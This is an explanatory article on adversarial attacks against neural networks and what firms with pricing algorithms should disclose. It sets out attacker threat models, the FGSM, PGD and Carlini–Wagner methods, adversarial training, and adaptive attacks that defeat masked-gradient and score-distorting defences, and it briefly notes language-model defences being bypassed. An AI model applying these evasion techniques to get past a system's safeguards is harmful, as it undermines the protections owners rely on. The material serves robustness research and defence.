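# Adversarial attacks on neural networks, what attackers gain from knowing the model, and how much firms should disclose about pricing systems

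## What adversarial attacks are and what an attacker can know

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model fail by choosing its inputs. The attacker usually alters an image, a file, a row of customer data or their own behavior in a market so that the unchanged model returns a wrong answer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), dates the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently worked out how to compute such inputs for neural networks. NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

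Most of the experiments concern image classifiers, but the problem is wider because many models take inputs from people who would profit from an error. One example is a pricing algorithm, a rule or learned model that turns market or customer data into prices without a person deciding each one. Its inputs can include competitors' prices, customers' details and purchased market data, each of which comes from somebody with an interest in the resulting price. How easily they can cause an error depends greatly on what they know about the model.

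### Inputs chosen to raise the loss

A neural network is a function that turns an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output. The function depends on the network's weights, $\theta$, a long list of numbers set during training. Developers measure the network's error with a loss, a single number that is low when the output is close to the correct answer $y$ and high when it is far off. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise or fall as each number that could change increases. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights in small steps over many examples to reduce the loss.

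An attacker who has the weights can run the same machinery on the input instead. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, put the two problems side by side. Training looks for the weights that minimise the loss. The attack holds the weights fixed and solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ \mathrm{loss}(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y).$$

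Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, the change the attacker adds to the input, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Under the maximum norm, a common choice for images, no pixel's value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under the Euclidean norm, the limit applies to the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. An adversarial example is an input $x+\delta$ that stays within the budget and makes the model answer wrongly.

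The lecture notes illustrate this with a photograph of a pig, which a classifier labels an airliner after the addition of noise too faint for a person to notice. The noise has to be chosen carefully, since random changes of a similar size rarely have this effect. It can also be very small. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, which matches the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. Those classifiers are long out of date, but in 2025 NIST still described protection against adversarial examples as an open challenge, in which the most promising defences either reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computation.

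An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer and is harder. Researchers require the change to the input to be small partly for convenience. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that someone disguising malware needs only a program that still does its damage, however much the file has changed. They call the norm-bounded problem, which caps the size of the change, a highly limited picture of real threats. They still defend it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

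### Attacks made of legal moves

Many attackers cannot edit a model's input directly. A pedestrian can step into the road but cannot change the pixels in a car's camera image. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, asked whether an attacker could make a model fail through ordinary actions alone. They attacked agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error for a reward. Such an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing its next action from what it observes. An adversarial policy is one trained to make a particular agent fail, using only moves that are legal in the environment they share.

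In one simulated game, a humanoid robot has to get past another robot to reach a finish line. A normally trained blocker won 47% of the games, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in contorted positions, and observing these positions was enough to disrupt the runner's movements.

The attacker now chooses a whole policy rather than a perturbation, and maximises its own expected reward over the game rather than the target's loss. The rules of the environment replace $\varepsilon$ as the limit on the attacker. Gleave and colleagues assume that the target stays fixed, as it does when a company validates a model and then freezes it. The attacker can then treat the target as part of the environment, which turns the two-player game into an ordinary one-player learning problem.

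### Six levels of knowledge

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, a statement of who the attacker is assumed to be. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) distinguishes capabilities, meaning what an attacker can alter, from knowledge, meaning what the attacker has access to or knows about. An attacker can have one without the other. For example, a person may be able to read a model's weights but unable to change its inputs, or may control an input while knowing nothing about the model.

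The levels below concern knowledge only.

| Level | What the attacker has | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | The architecture and the trained weights, and so every gradient | White-box |
| Architecture or training data | The design of the network, or its data or similar data, without the weights | Grey-box |
| Scores | A numerical output for each query, such as a confidence for every class | Black-box (score-based) |
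| Labels only | The final decision for each query | Black-box (decision-based) |
| Observed behaviour only | The target's actions in an environment that the attacker shares with it | Black-box |
| No contact before the attack | No output from the target until the attack itself | No-box |

*A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) counts a query as one input sent to the target together with whatever the attacker observes in return. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) uses "no-box" for attackers with no knowledge of the model and no direct access to it.

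The order of the table is only rough. An attacker who holds the training data but cannot query the model is not clearly better off than one who can send a million queries but has no data. An attacker with "observed behaviour only" can still have extensive access. Gleave and colleagues gave their attacker no weights or internal activations, but it could play against the target an unlimited number of times.

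Researchers use the terms "white-box" and "black-box" loosely. Carlini and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the model and its parameters. NIST adds the training data, and *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that work on tables of data, adds the distribution from which the training data came. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), a survey of attacks that reveal whether a record was in the training data, notes that some research described as black-box gives the attacker grey-box knowledge. *Divided We Fall* (2025) seems to go too far in treating white-box access as out of reach for real attackers and useful mainly for testing. NIST observes that organisations increasingly build on pretrained models, and where a developer has published such a model, an attacker can obtain the same starting weights.

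An attacker at any of the six levels may also know about the defence, which is whatever the owner has added to blunt attacks, such as a filter for suspicious inputs. This knowledge is separate from knowledge of the model. Someone who sees only the model's labels may have read a description of the filter, while an employee with a copy of the weights may never have heard of it. NIST's definition of white-box knowledge includes knowledge of the defence, whereas *Divided We Fall* defines a black-box attacker as one who does not even know whether a defence exists. Carlini and colleagues reject that assumption and hold that a designer should expect attackers to know how the defence works even when they have only black-box access to the model. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence in use is called an adaptive attack.

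### Why "black-box" is too coarse a label

Three of the six levels share the name "black-box", and attackers within each of them can differ in what they bring along. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (the title is short for "systematization of knowledge"), sorted 164 published attacks on image classifiers by what each one assumes about the attacker. They use four dimensions:

- Interactive queries: whether the attacker can try inputs on the target before committing to a final one. A malware author who cannot reach the victim's scanner has no such chance.
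- Detail of the feedback: the predicted label alone, scores for the few most likely labels, or scores for every label.
- Quality of the attacker's own data: whether its distribution overlaps with that of the target's training data completely, partly or not at all.
- Quantity of that data: whether the attacker has enough to train a useful model of its own.

Pretrained models that anyone can download form a side axis, because an attacker who uses one benefits indirectly from the data behind it.

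The differences along these dimensions are large. Within 10,000 queries, the best attack that received only labels succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that received full scores succeeded almost every time. The attacker's own resources also matter. In another experiment, the Square Attack, a random search guided by scores, needed 2,317 queries on average. When the attacker first prepared candidate inputs on four substitute models, which stand in for the target, and used the Square Attack only on the candidates that failed, the average dropped to 117. Both versions reached 100% success. All of these attackers are "black-box", so a firm told only that its model resists black-box attacks would not know which of them its engineers meant.

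However, more information does not automatically help an attacker. Suya and colleagues built an attack for the intermediate case in which the target returns its top label with a score, and over most of the range it did worse than an existing attack that ignored the score. Extra information helps only if someone has found a method that uses it, and for many combinations nobody had. Suya and colleagues' survey found only one earlier attack designed for partial scores, although commercial image services commonly return them.

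Figures from different sources need the same care. NIST writes that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which seems to conflict with a 20% success rate at 10,000. The figures probably differ because the comparison of feedback by Suya and colleagues concerned targeted attacks, which are much harder than untargeted ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on AI acting in the physical world, states that success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared across different ones.

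### Where a pricing system falls on these levels

A pricing system has inputs, a model and prices, and different people have access to each.

Probably nobody outside the firm sees all the inputs, but many outsiders control some of them. Customers supply their own details, rivals set their own prices, and a data company provides its feed. Gleave and colleagues describe the same situation in financial trading, where an attacker can send orders to an exchange that will appear in the target's market data, but cannot change anyone else's orders. A retailer whose competitor tracks its prices is in much the same position.

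The firm's engineers, and any vendor that built the model, have access to its weights and gradients. Another client of that vendor may know only the architecture. NIST lists another kind of grey-box knowledge that it considers important in finance, the feature representation, which is the set of quantities the model takes in and the form they take. A rival who knew that a pricing model tracked, say, the lowest competing offer and the hour of the day would have some grey-box knowledge without having seen any code.

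The owner of an image classifier can return a label and withhold the scores. A seller can withhold less, because posted prices are public and the output is itself a number. A customer who requests two quotes with one detail changed learns how the price responds to that detail, much as a score-based attacker learns from changes in confidence. A website that quotes on request therefore gives customers something close to score access, unless it rounds its prices coarsely. A customer who learns only whether a discount applies has label access. A rival who watches the posted price has observed behaviour, although it can also make slow, noisy queries by changing its own price and waiting for the response. A data supplier might never look at the price, and so have no contact with the target before the attack, but still control an input directly. This is why what an attacker knows and what it can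 alter need separate entries.

The definition of success also has to change, because there is often no correct price $y$ against which to measure a loss. Schwinn and colleagues give a more general form of the problem that fits better, in which the attacker looks for the permitted input that moves the output furthest from what it would otherwise have been. Someone attacking a pricing system would usually also want to move the price in a particular direction, since a customer wants it lower and a rival may want it higher. The attacker's budget then depends more on money and plausibility than on any norm.

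There is less direct evidence on models that return a number than on classifiers. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) includes a test in which the attacker lacked a regression model's training data and its prior (the model's assumptions before it is trained on any data), and instead used other data from the same source and a different prior. Weak attacks worked about as well as they did with full knowledge, but stronger ones were clearly less effective than they were with full knowledge. Attacks on the model's whole predicted distribution, rather than its average, failed at every strength. This is one experiment on one regression problem, so it is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

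In 2023, Suya and colleagues surveyed published attacks and found none that assumed an attacker with ample but only partly overlapping data, although they thought this was perhaps the most realistic case. This gap matters to firms because a rival in the same market is likely to have plenty of data that resembles the target's training data without matching it. The lack of published attacks doesn't mean that such attackers are harmless.

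This raises two questions for a firm that sets prices by algorithm. How much does each level of knowledge help someone who wants to move the price, measured by queries saved, data no longer needed and attempts that succeed? Given the answer, what should the firm reveal about its system, and to whom?

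## Attacks that use the model's weights

White-box access lets an attacker compute gradients for the input itself, as Christian Szegedy and co-authors did with image classifiers in 2013. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce a wrong label of their choice. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the problem they solved as

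$$\min_{x'} \; c\,\|x'-x\|_2^2 + \mathrm{loss}(x', t).$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the altered one and $t$ is the label the attacker wants. The first term penalises distance from the original, the second falls as the model's answer approaches $t$, and $c$ sets the balance between them. Szegedy and co-authors used L-BFGS, a general gradient-based optimisation algorithm, and repeated the search with different values of $c$ to find the closest image that the model would label $t$. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that they needed an optimiser because adversarial images are too rare for random sampling to find efficiently.

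Goodfellow and colleagues list two further findings from that work, which any explanation has to account for. An image altered to fool one network often fooled others with a different architecture or different training data. Simple linear classifiers were also vulnerable, so depth alone could not be the cause.

### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, contrary to the speculation at the time that they were too non-linear. Their argument starts with a model that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs.

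Suppose a model computes the score $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, and the attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. A change $\eta$ shifts the score by $w \cdot \eta$. Each term $w_i\eta_i$ is largest when $\eta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$, in which case it adds $\varepsilon|w_i|$. The best change is therefore

$$\eta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad \text{which shifts the score by } \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

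If $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker raises the first and third inputs by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. The score rises by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35, and no other change within the budget raises it more.

If the $n$ weights have average magnitude $m$, the shift is $\varepsilon m n$. It grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by no more than $\varepsilon$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If every weight had magnitude 1, an $\varepsilon$ of just 0.001 would shift the score by about 3.1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically shift it by about 0.055. This is why random noise rarely fools a classifier when carefully chosen noise does. An attacker who controls only a few of a pricing model's inputs can usually shift its score less, though a large weight on one of those inputs could make up for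 that.

Neural networks aren't linear, so the argument applies only as far as they behave like linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues thought they largely do, because designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks made of many linear pieces. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the networks behaved less linearly in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that these results falsify the assumption behind the linear explanation.

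That conclusion seems too strong. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from ordinary images to adversarial versions and recorded the network's raw score for the wrong class along the way. The score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The score can stay close to linear even when the path crosses many joints, so both measurements can be right. The linear argument is probably a good approximation for small changes and a worse one as the budget grows.

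### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single list of weights that multiplies its inputs, but close to any given input the gradient does the same job. Goodfellow and colleagues put the gradient in place of $w$ and called the result the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \mathrm{loss}(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attacker needs the architecture, the weights and the correct label $y$. They run the input through the network to get the loss (a forward pass), then trace the loss back through the layers to get its gradient with respect to each input value (a backward pass). They then move each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. The attack takes only these two passes, however many input values there are. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the label they want and steps in the direction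 that lowers it. If the model returns a price, the attacker could differentiate the price itself and learn from one backward pass how it responds to every input value.

For logistic regression, a linear model that separates two classes, the method is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Their attack raised the error rate to 99%, using an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 on a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is ink. They justified this large change by noting that such images are essentially black and white. A deeper network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. These are small models from 2014, but they show that an attack using a single gradient can make an undefended network misclassify most of its inputs.

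### Projected gradient descent

A single large step relies on the gradient staying roughly the same across the whole budget. When it changes along the way, an attacker does better with several small steps and a new gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard version of this attack, projected gradient descent, the centre of their work. Under the maximum norm it works as follows:

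1. Start from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every input by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget, so that any input more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value returns to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

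Suppose a pixel starts at its original value of 100, with $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel reaches 108 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, the pixel can move back down, a correction that the one-step method cannot make.

The attacker needs the same knowledge as before, but each step takes another forward and backward pass, and each restart repeats the whole run. Mądry and colleagues show how much the extra computation helps against a handwriting classifier they had trained to resist attack, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The numbers of passes below follow from their settings.

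| Attack | Forward and backward passes per image | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 1 | 95.6% |
| 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

A one-step attack makes the model look considerably safer than it is, but the returns from adding steps fall quickly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a defended network kept 56.1% accuracy against one step, 50.0% against seven and 45.8% against twenty.

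Mądry and colleagues also ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better, so a network that resists projected gradient descent would resist the others too. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network. In late 2020, the public leaderboard RobustBench listed the network's accuracy at 44.04% under a stronger set of attacks, less than two points below the original result.

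### The Carlini–Wagner attack

With the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, the attacker sets a budget and tries to increase the model's loss as much as possible within it. Carlini and Wagner instead chose the wrong answer in advance and looked for the smallest change to the input that produces it, as Szegedy and co-authors had done. In the linear example above, if the decision flips once the score has risen by 0.21, the smallest sufficient budget is 0.21 / 3.5 = 0.06. A deep network has no such formula, so the attacker has to search for the smallest change.

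Carlini and Wagner built versions of the attack for three ways of measuring a change. The Euclidean version solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; 0\Big).$$

$Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, before the network converts scores into probabilities. The function $f$ measures how far the score of the target class $t$ is below the highest score, and it is zero when the two are equal.

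Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for $f$, and the worst found changes about three times as large as the best did. The worst was the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of a classifier's error and the candidate that earlier work had suggested most often. Its gradient is tiny near the original image, so the search doesn't move unless $c$ is enormous. Once the image starts to change, the gradient grows very quickly, and the enormous $c$ makes the loss outweigh the term that keeps the change small. Raw scores change at a steadier rate, so one value of $c$ can work throughout the search.

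The attack also writes each pixel as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(v)+1)$ and searches over $v$. This expression always lies between 0 and 1, so the search cannot produce an impossible pixel value. The best choice of $c$ is usually the smallest value that still yields the wrong label. To find it, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values by binary search and took 10,000 gradient steps for each.

That comes to 200,000 forward and backward passes for one image, compared with one for the fast gradient sign method. Most of these passes were a precaution, since the search usually came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps. The attacker again needs the architecture and weights, and must also be able to read the raw scores.

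In return, the attack finds very small changes. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner changed the output of Inception v3, a large image classifier of the time, by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Their attacks also succeeded on every image they tried against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, because a model that survives it may fail against a better attack. A proven lower bound would guarantee a minimum level of robustness, but Carlini and Wagner describe it as substantially harder to obtain.

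### Training on adversarial examples

The most widely studied defence, adversarial training, puts attacks into the training process. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min–max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{loss}(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem again. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses weights that keep the average loss over the data ($\mathbb{E}$) low even after the worst permitted change. In practice, for each batch of training examples, the developer attacks the examples using the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered examples.

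If the loss were small for every permitted change, no attack within the budget could succeed. However, the developer finds only an approximate worst case, so adversarial training provides evidence of robustness but does not prove it.

How well adversarial training works depends heavily on the attack used to generate the training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on examples from the fast gradient sign method and cut a network's error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, when large changes to the input are allowed, such networks adapt to the narrow set of examples that this one-step method produces and show no robustness to projected gradient descent. They trained on examples from seven steps of projected gradient descent instead. This needs larger networks, and their smallest ones gave the same answer to every image.

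Stronger attacks also require more computation during training. Training with ten attack steps has since become common on CIFAR-10, and each iteration then takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

The defended model also makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.2% on unaltered images after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with undefended ones. Where the accuracy of an undefended model with the same architecture was known, the average loss in accuracy ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points across four benchmarks. The paper also reports gaps of up to 29.5 points against the best undefended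 model of any kind, but these partly reflect differences in architecture. The matched comparisons are fairer, though they could understate the loss if a defended model had extra training data that its undefended counterpart lacked.

Bunzel suggests that a business might accept a 2-point loss in accuracy in exchange for protection against attacks, but find the model unusable after a 10-point loss. The loss affects all ordinary customers, even if nobody attacks the model. However, these figures come from image classification and may not apply to pricing.

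### How well the best defended models hold up

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. RobustBench measures it with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks: two refined versions of projected gradient descent, FAB, and the score-based Square Attack (*Auto-ART*, 2026). The attacks that use gradients have full access to the model. The table shows progress on CIFAR-10 when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps ($\varepsilon = 8/255$). The first three rows come from the late-2020 leaderboard and the last two from the February 2026 list by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*.

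| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best defended model therefore still loses 20 points of accuracy to changes of about 3% in each colour value, on a task with only ten classes. Progress has also slowed. The ten highest entries on the February 2026 list all date from 2023 or 2024, and Bunzel's comparison, published in July 2026, includes no CIFAR-10 model newer than 2024.

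Bunzel names a different model, MeanSparse, as the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues list MeanSparse at 73.10%. They aim to show the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, so an attack outside the standard set probably explains the difference. If so, 73.71% is the safer figure for the current best accuracy.

To keep the scores reliable, Croce and colleagues generally exclude defences that give no useful gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation inside the model, because these often only make gradient attacks harder.

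All these figures apply to one kind of change and one budget. *Auto-ART* describes a separate benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. In the worst case across those attacks, robustness was below random guessing. Adversarial training can also make a model worse at handling other disturbances. In a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for a normally trained model and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three defended ones, though adversarial training helps on average across all the types of corruption they use. A firm that defends its model against one expected manipulation should still test it against others.

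Larger models and more data raise robust accuracy, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images. The curves they fitted to the results level off near 90% robust accuracy. Their best model used a little over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Reaching human performance by scale alone would require about $10^{30}$, which they estimate would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

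Part of the remaining gap comes from the benchmark. When Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that fooled their best model, some no longer looked like the class on their label. They estimate that this is true of about 10% of adversarial images, so people would also score only about 90%. The best model is therefore 26 points short of a perfect score but only about 16 points short of human performance. The estimate is rough because the human study was small.

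Scale may help even less outside image classification. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research in which larger language models performed better in ordinary use but were not consistently more robust.

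## Whether hiding the defence protects the model

The best robust accuracies above were measured against attackers who have the weights and know how the developer trained the model. Cryptographers have long warned against relying on secrecy, as a firm would if it hid its defence in the hope of improving on these figures. Kerckhoffs's principle, from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers, holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applies the same standard to machine learning, assuming that the attacker knows the design of the defence and has plenty of computing power.

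The principle rests on a key being easier to keep secret than a design. Many people know a design, and replacing it is slow and expensive. A key is a random string that its owner can replace in seconds, and in a good cipher a wrong guess reveals nothing about the right one.

### What could serve as the key

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list what the owner of a model might keep secret: the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, any randomness the model uses when it answers, and access to the model itself. They argue that a credible defence should at least assume that attackers know the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. Under that assumption, the owner could still keep the weights, the training data and the randomness secret.

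The weights make a poor secret key, because replacing them means retraining the model, and every answer it gives reveals a little about them. An attacker may not need them anyway, since an image altered to fool one network often fools others. The training data is little better, because a rival may hold similar data.

Randomness looks more promising. A defence can alter each input at random before classifying it, using a new draw each time. Athalye and colleagues gave their attacker the weights, the full defence and the distribution of the draws, but not the draws themselves. This is close to Kerckhoffs's setting, with the draw as the key.

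### How a defence can hide the gradient and leave the weakness

Many defences work by gradient masking, which deprives the attacker of a useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one decimal place before passing the image to the classifier. A pixel at 0.66 becomes 0.7, and still does if the attacker nudges it to 0.67. The output does not change, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. However, a pixel moved to 0.76 reaches the classifier as 0.8, and the classifier itself is as easy to fool as before.

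An attacker who knows about the rounding can work around it. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole system is the classifier's gradient multiplied by the slope of the rounding step, which is zero. The attacker runs the forward pass with the rounding in place, but on the backward pass treats the rounding as if it had returned its input unchanged, with a slope of one. If $g$ is the rounding step and $f$ the classifier, this gives

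$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Athalye and colleagues call the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. It replaces the awkward step with any smooth approximation. This makes each gradient slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more iterations.

Randomness also spoils the gradient, because a gradient computed for one draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker's answer is to make draws of their own and average over them:

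$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

Here each $t_i$ is one random alteration and $k$ is the number of draws. Ten draws per step were enough against a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers had called an attack over many such patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and produced the wrong label they wanted for every image. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked on ten draws out of ten.

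The random draw therefore did not work as a secret key, even though the attacker never learned its value. A random secret protects a model only if an input that fools the model under one value of the secret fails under most others, and these altered images fooled it under nearly every value.

A defence can also mask gradients by running the input through a long loop of computations, such as repeatedly adjusting an image to make it look more natural. The gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows too large to use as it passes back through the loop. The attacker can again use a smooth stand-in for the loop, or search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

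Masking often shows up in the designers' own results. Attacks that use gradients should do at least as well as attacks that don't, and an attacker who can change the input without limit should always succeed. One defence, thermometer encoding, converts each pixel into a row of on-off values. Its designers reported that the defended model was 80% accurate against a gradient attack but only 67% accurate against adversarial images made using a different model, which suggests that their gradient attack was not working properly.

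### What happened when attackers knew the defence

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed without mathematical proof that they resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks above defeated six of those completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below what the designers had claimed.

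Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, and the share of papers that did so rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then chose 13 defences from three leading conferences and got past every one. The table gives examples from both studies.

| Defence | Year of re-test | Accuracy claimed under attack | Accuracy measured |
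|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 2018 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Several networks combined by an error-correcting code | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
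| An ensemble of deliberately different networks | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Blending the input with other images | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |

The budget is about 8/255 in every row except the ensemble's, where it is 0.01. Two of the defences reduced robustness. In the 2018 tests, adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on its own but only 30% when combined with thermometer encoding. This is probably because the developers had generated their training examples with an attack that the encoding weakened.

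Tramèr and colleagues had the source code for all 13 defences, so their results don't directly measure how much hiding a defence would protect a model. Some of their figures do allow a rough estimate. The model that blends images kept 63.4% accuracy against an attack that ignored the blending and 43.9% against one that allowed for it. Without the defence, the same model kept 42.5%, so nearly all of the protection depended on the attacker's ignorance. A detector that looked for unstable scores supposedly caught 71.4% of adversarial images, but it caught none once the attackers made images with scores like those of ordinary ones.

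Secrecy might have protected the blending model and the detector for a time, but it would not have protected the ensemble, which the attackers defeated without special knowledge. Tripling the step size of the ordinary attack cut the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a second standard attack lowered it further.

Language-model defences have done no better. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 recent ones, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

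### Defences that distort the scores

A firm that keeps its weights private can also protect its model by distorting the scores it returns. In a score-based attack, the attacker tries small changes to an input and keeps those that reduce the margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the next. A score-distorting defence changes the scores so that the attacker sees a false margin, but it leaves the top label alone, so ordinary users still get the same decision.

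An early version of a 2022 defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers divides margins into intervals of width $\tau$ and reverses the slope within each. For a true margin $L$, it reports

$$D(L) = 2\lfloor L/\tau \rfloor\,\tau + \tau - L,$$

where $\lfloor L/\tau \rfloor$ is $L/\tau$ rounded down. With $\tau = 6$, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. An attacker who has made progress sees the margin rise and discards the change.

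An attacker who knows about the defence can look for higher margins instead. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) tested an attacker who switches direction whenever progress stalls. On one image classifier, with 2,500 queries per image, the defence kept 79.9% accuracy against the ordinary Square Attack and 17.5% against the switching version. A later form of the defence, which mixes rising and falling stretches, kept 61.7% against the ordinary attack and 41.5% against the switching one. The undefended model kept 3.1% against the ordinary attack, so the defence still had some value within that number of queries even when the attacker understood it.

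Fu and colleagues propose a replacement that switches between two formulas inside each interval. In the first interval, it returns either $h\tau + (1-h)L$ or $h\tau - hL$, depending on which of many narrow bands $L$ falls in. A better attack lowers the returned value under the first formula and raises it under the second. They argue that the attacker cannot tell which formula applies. The lowest accuracy they measured on the same classifier across four attack tactics was 66.3%.

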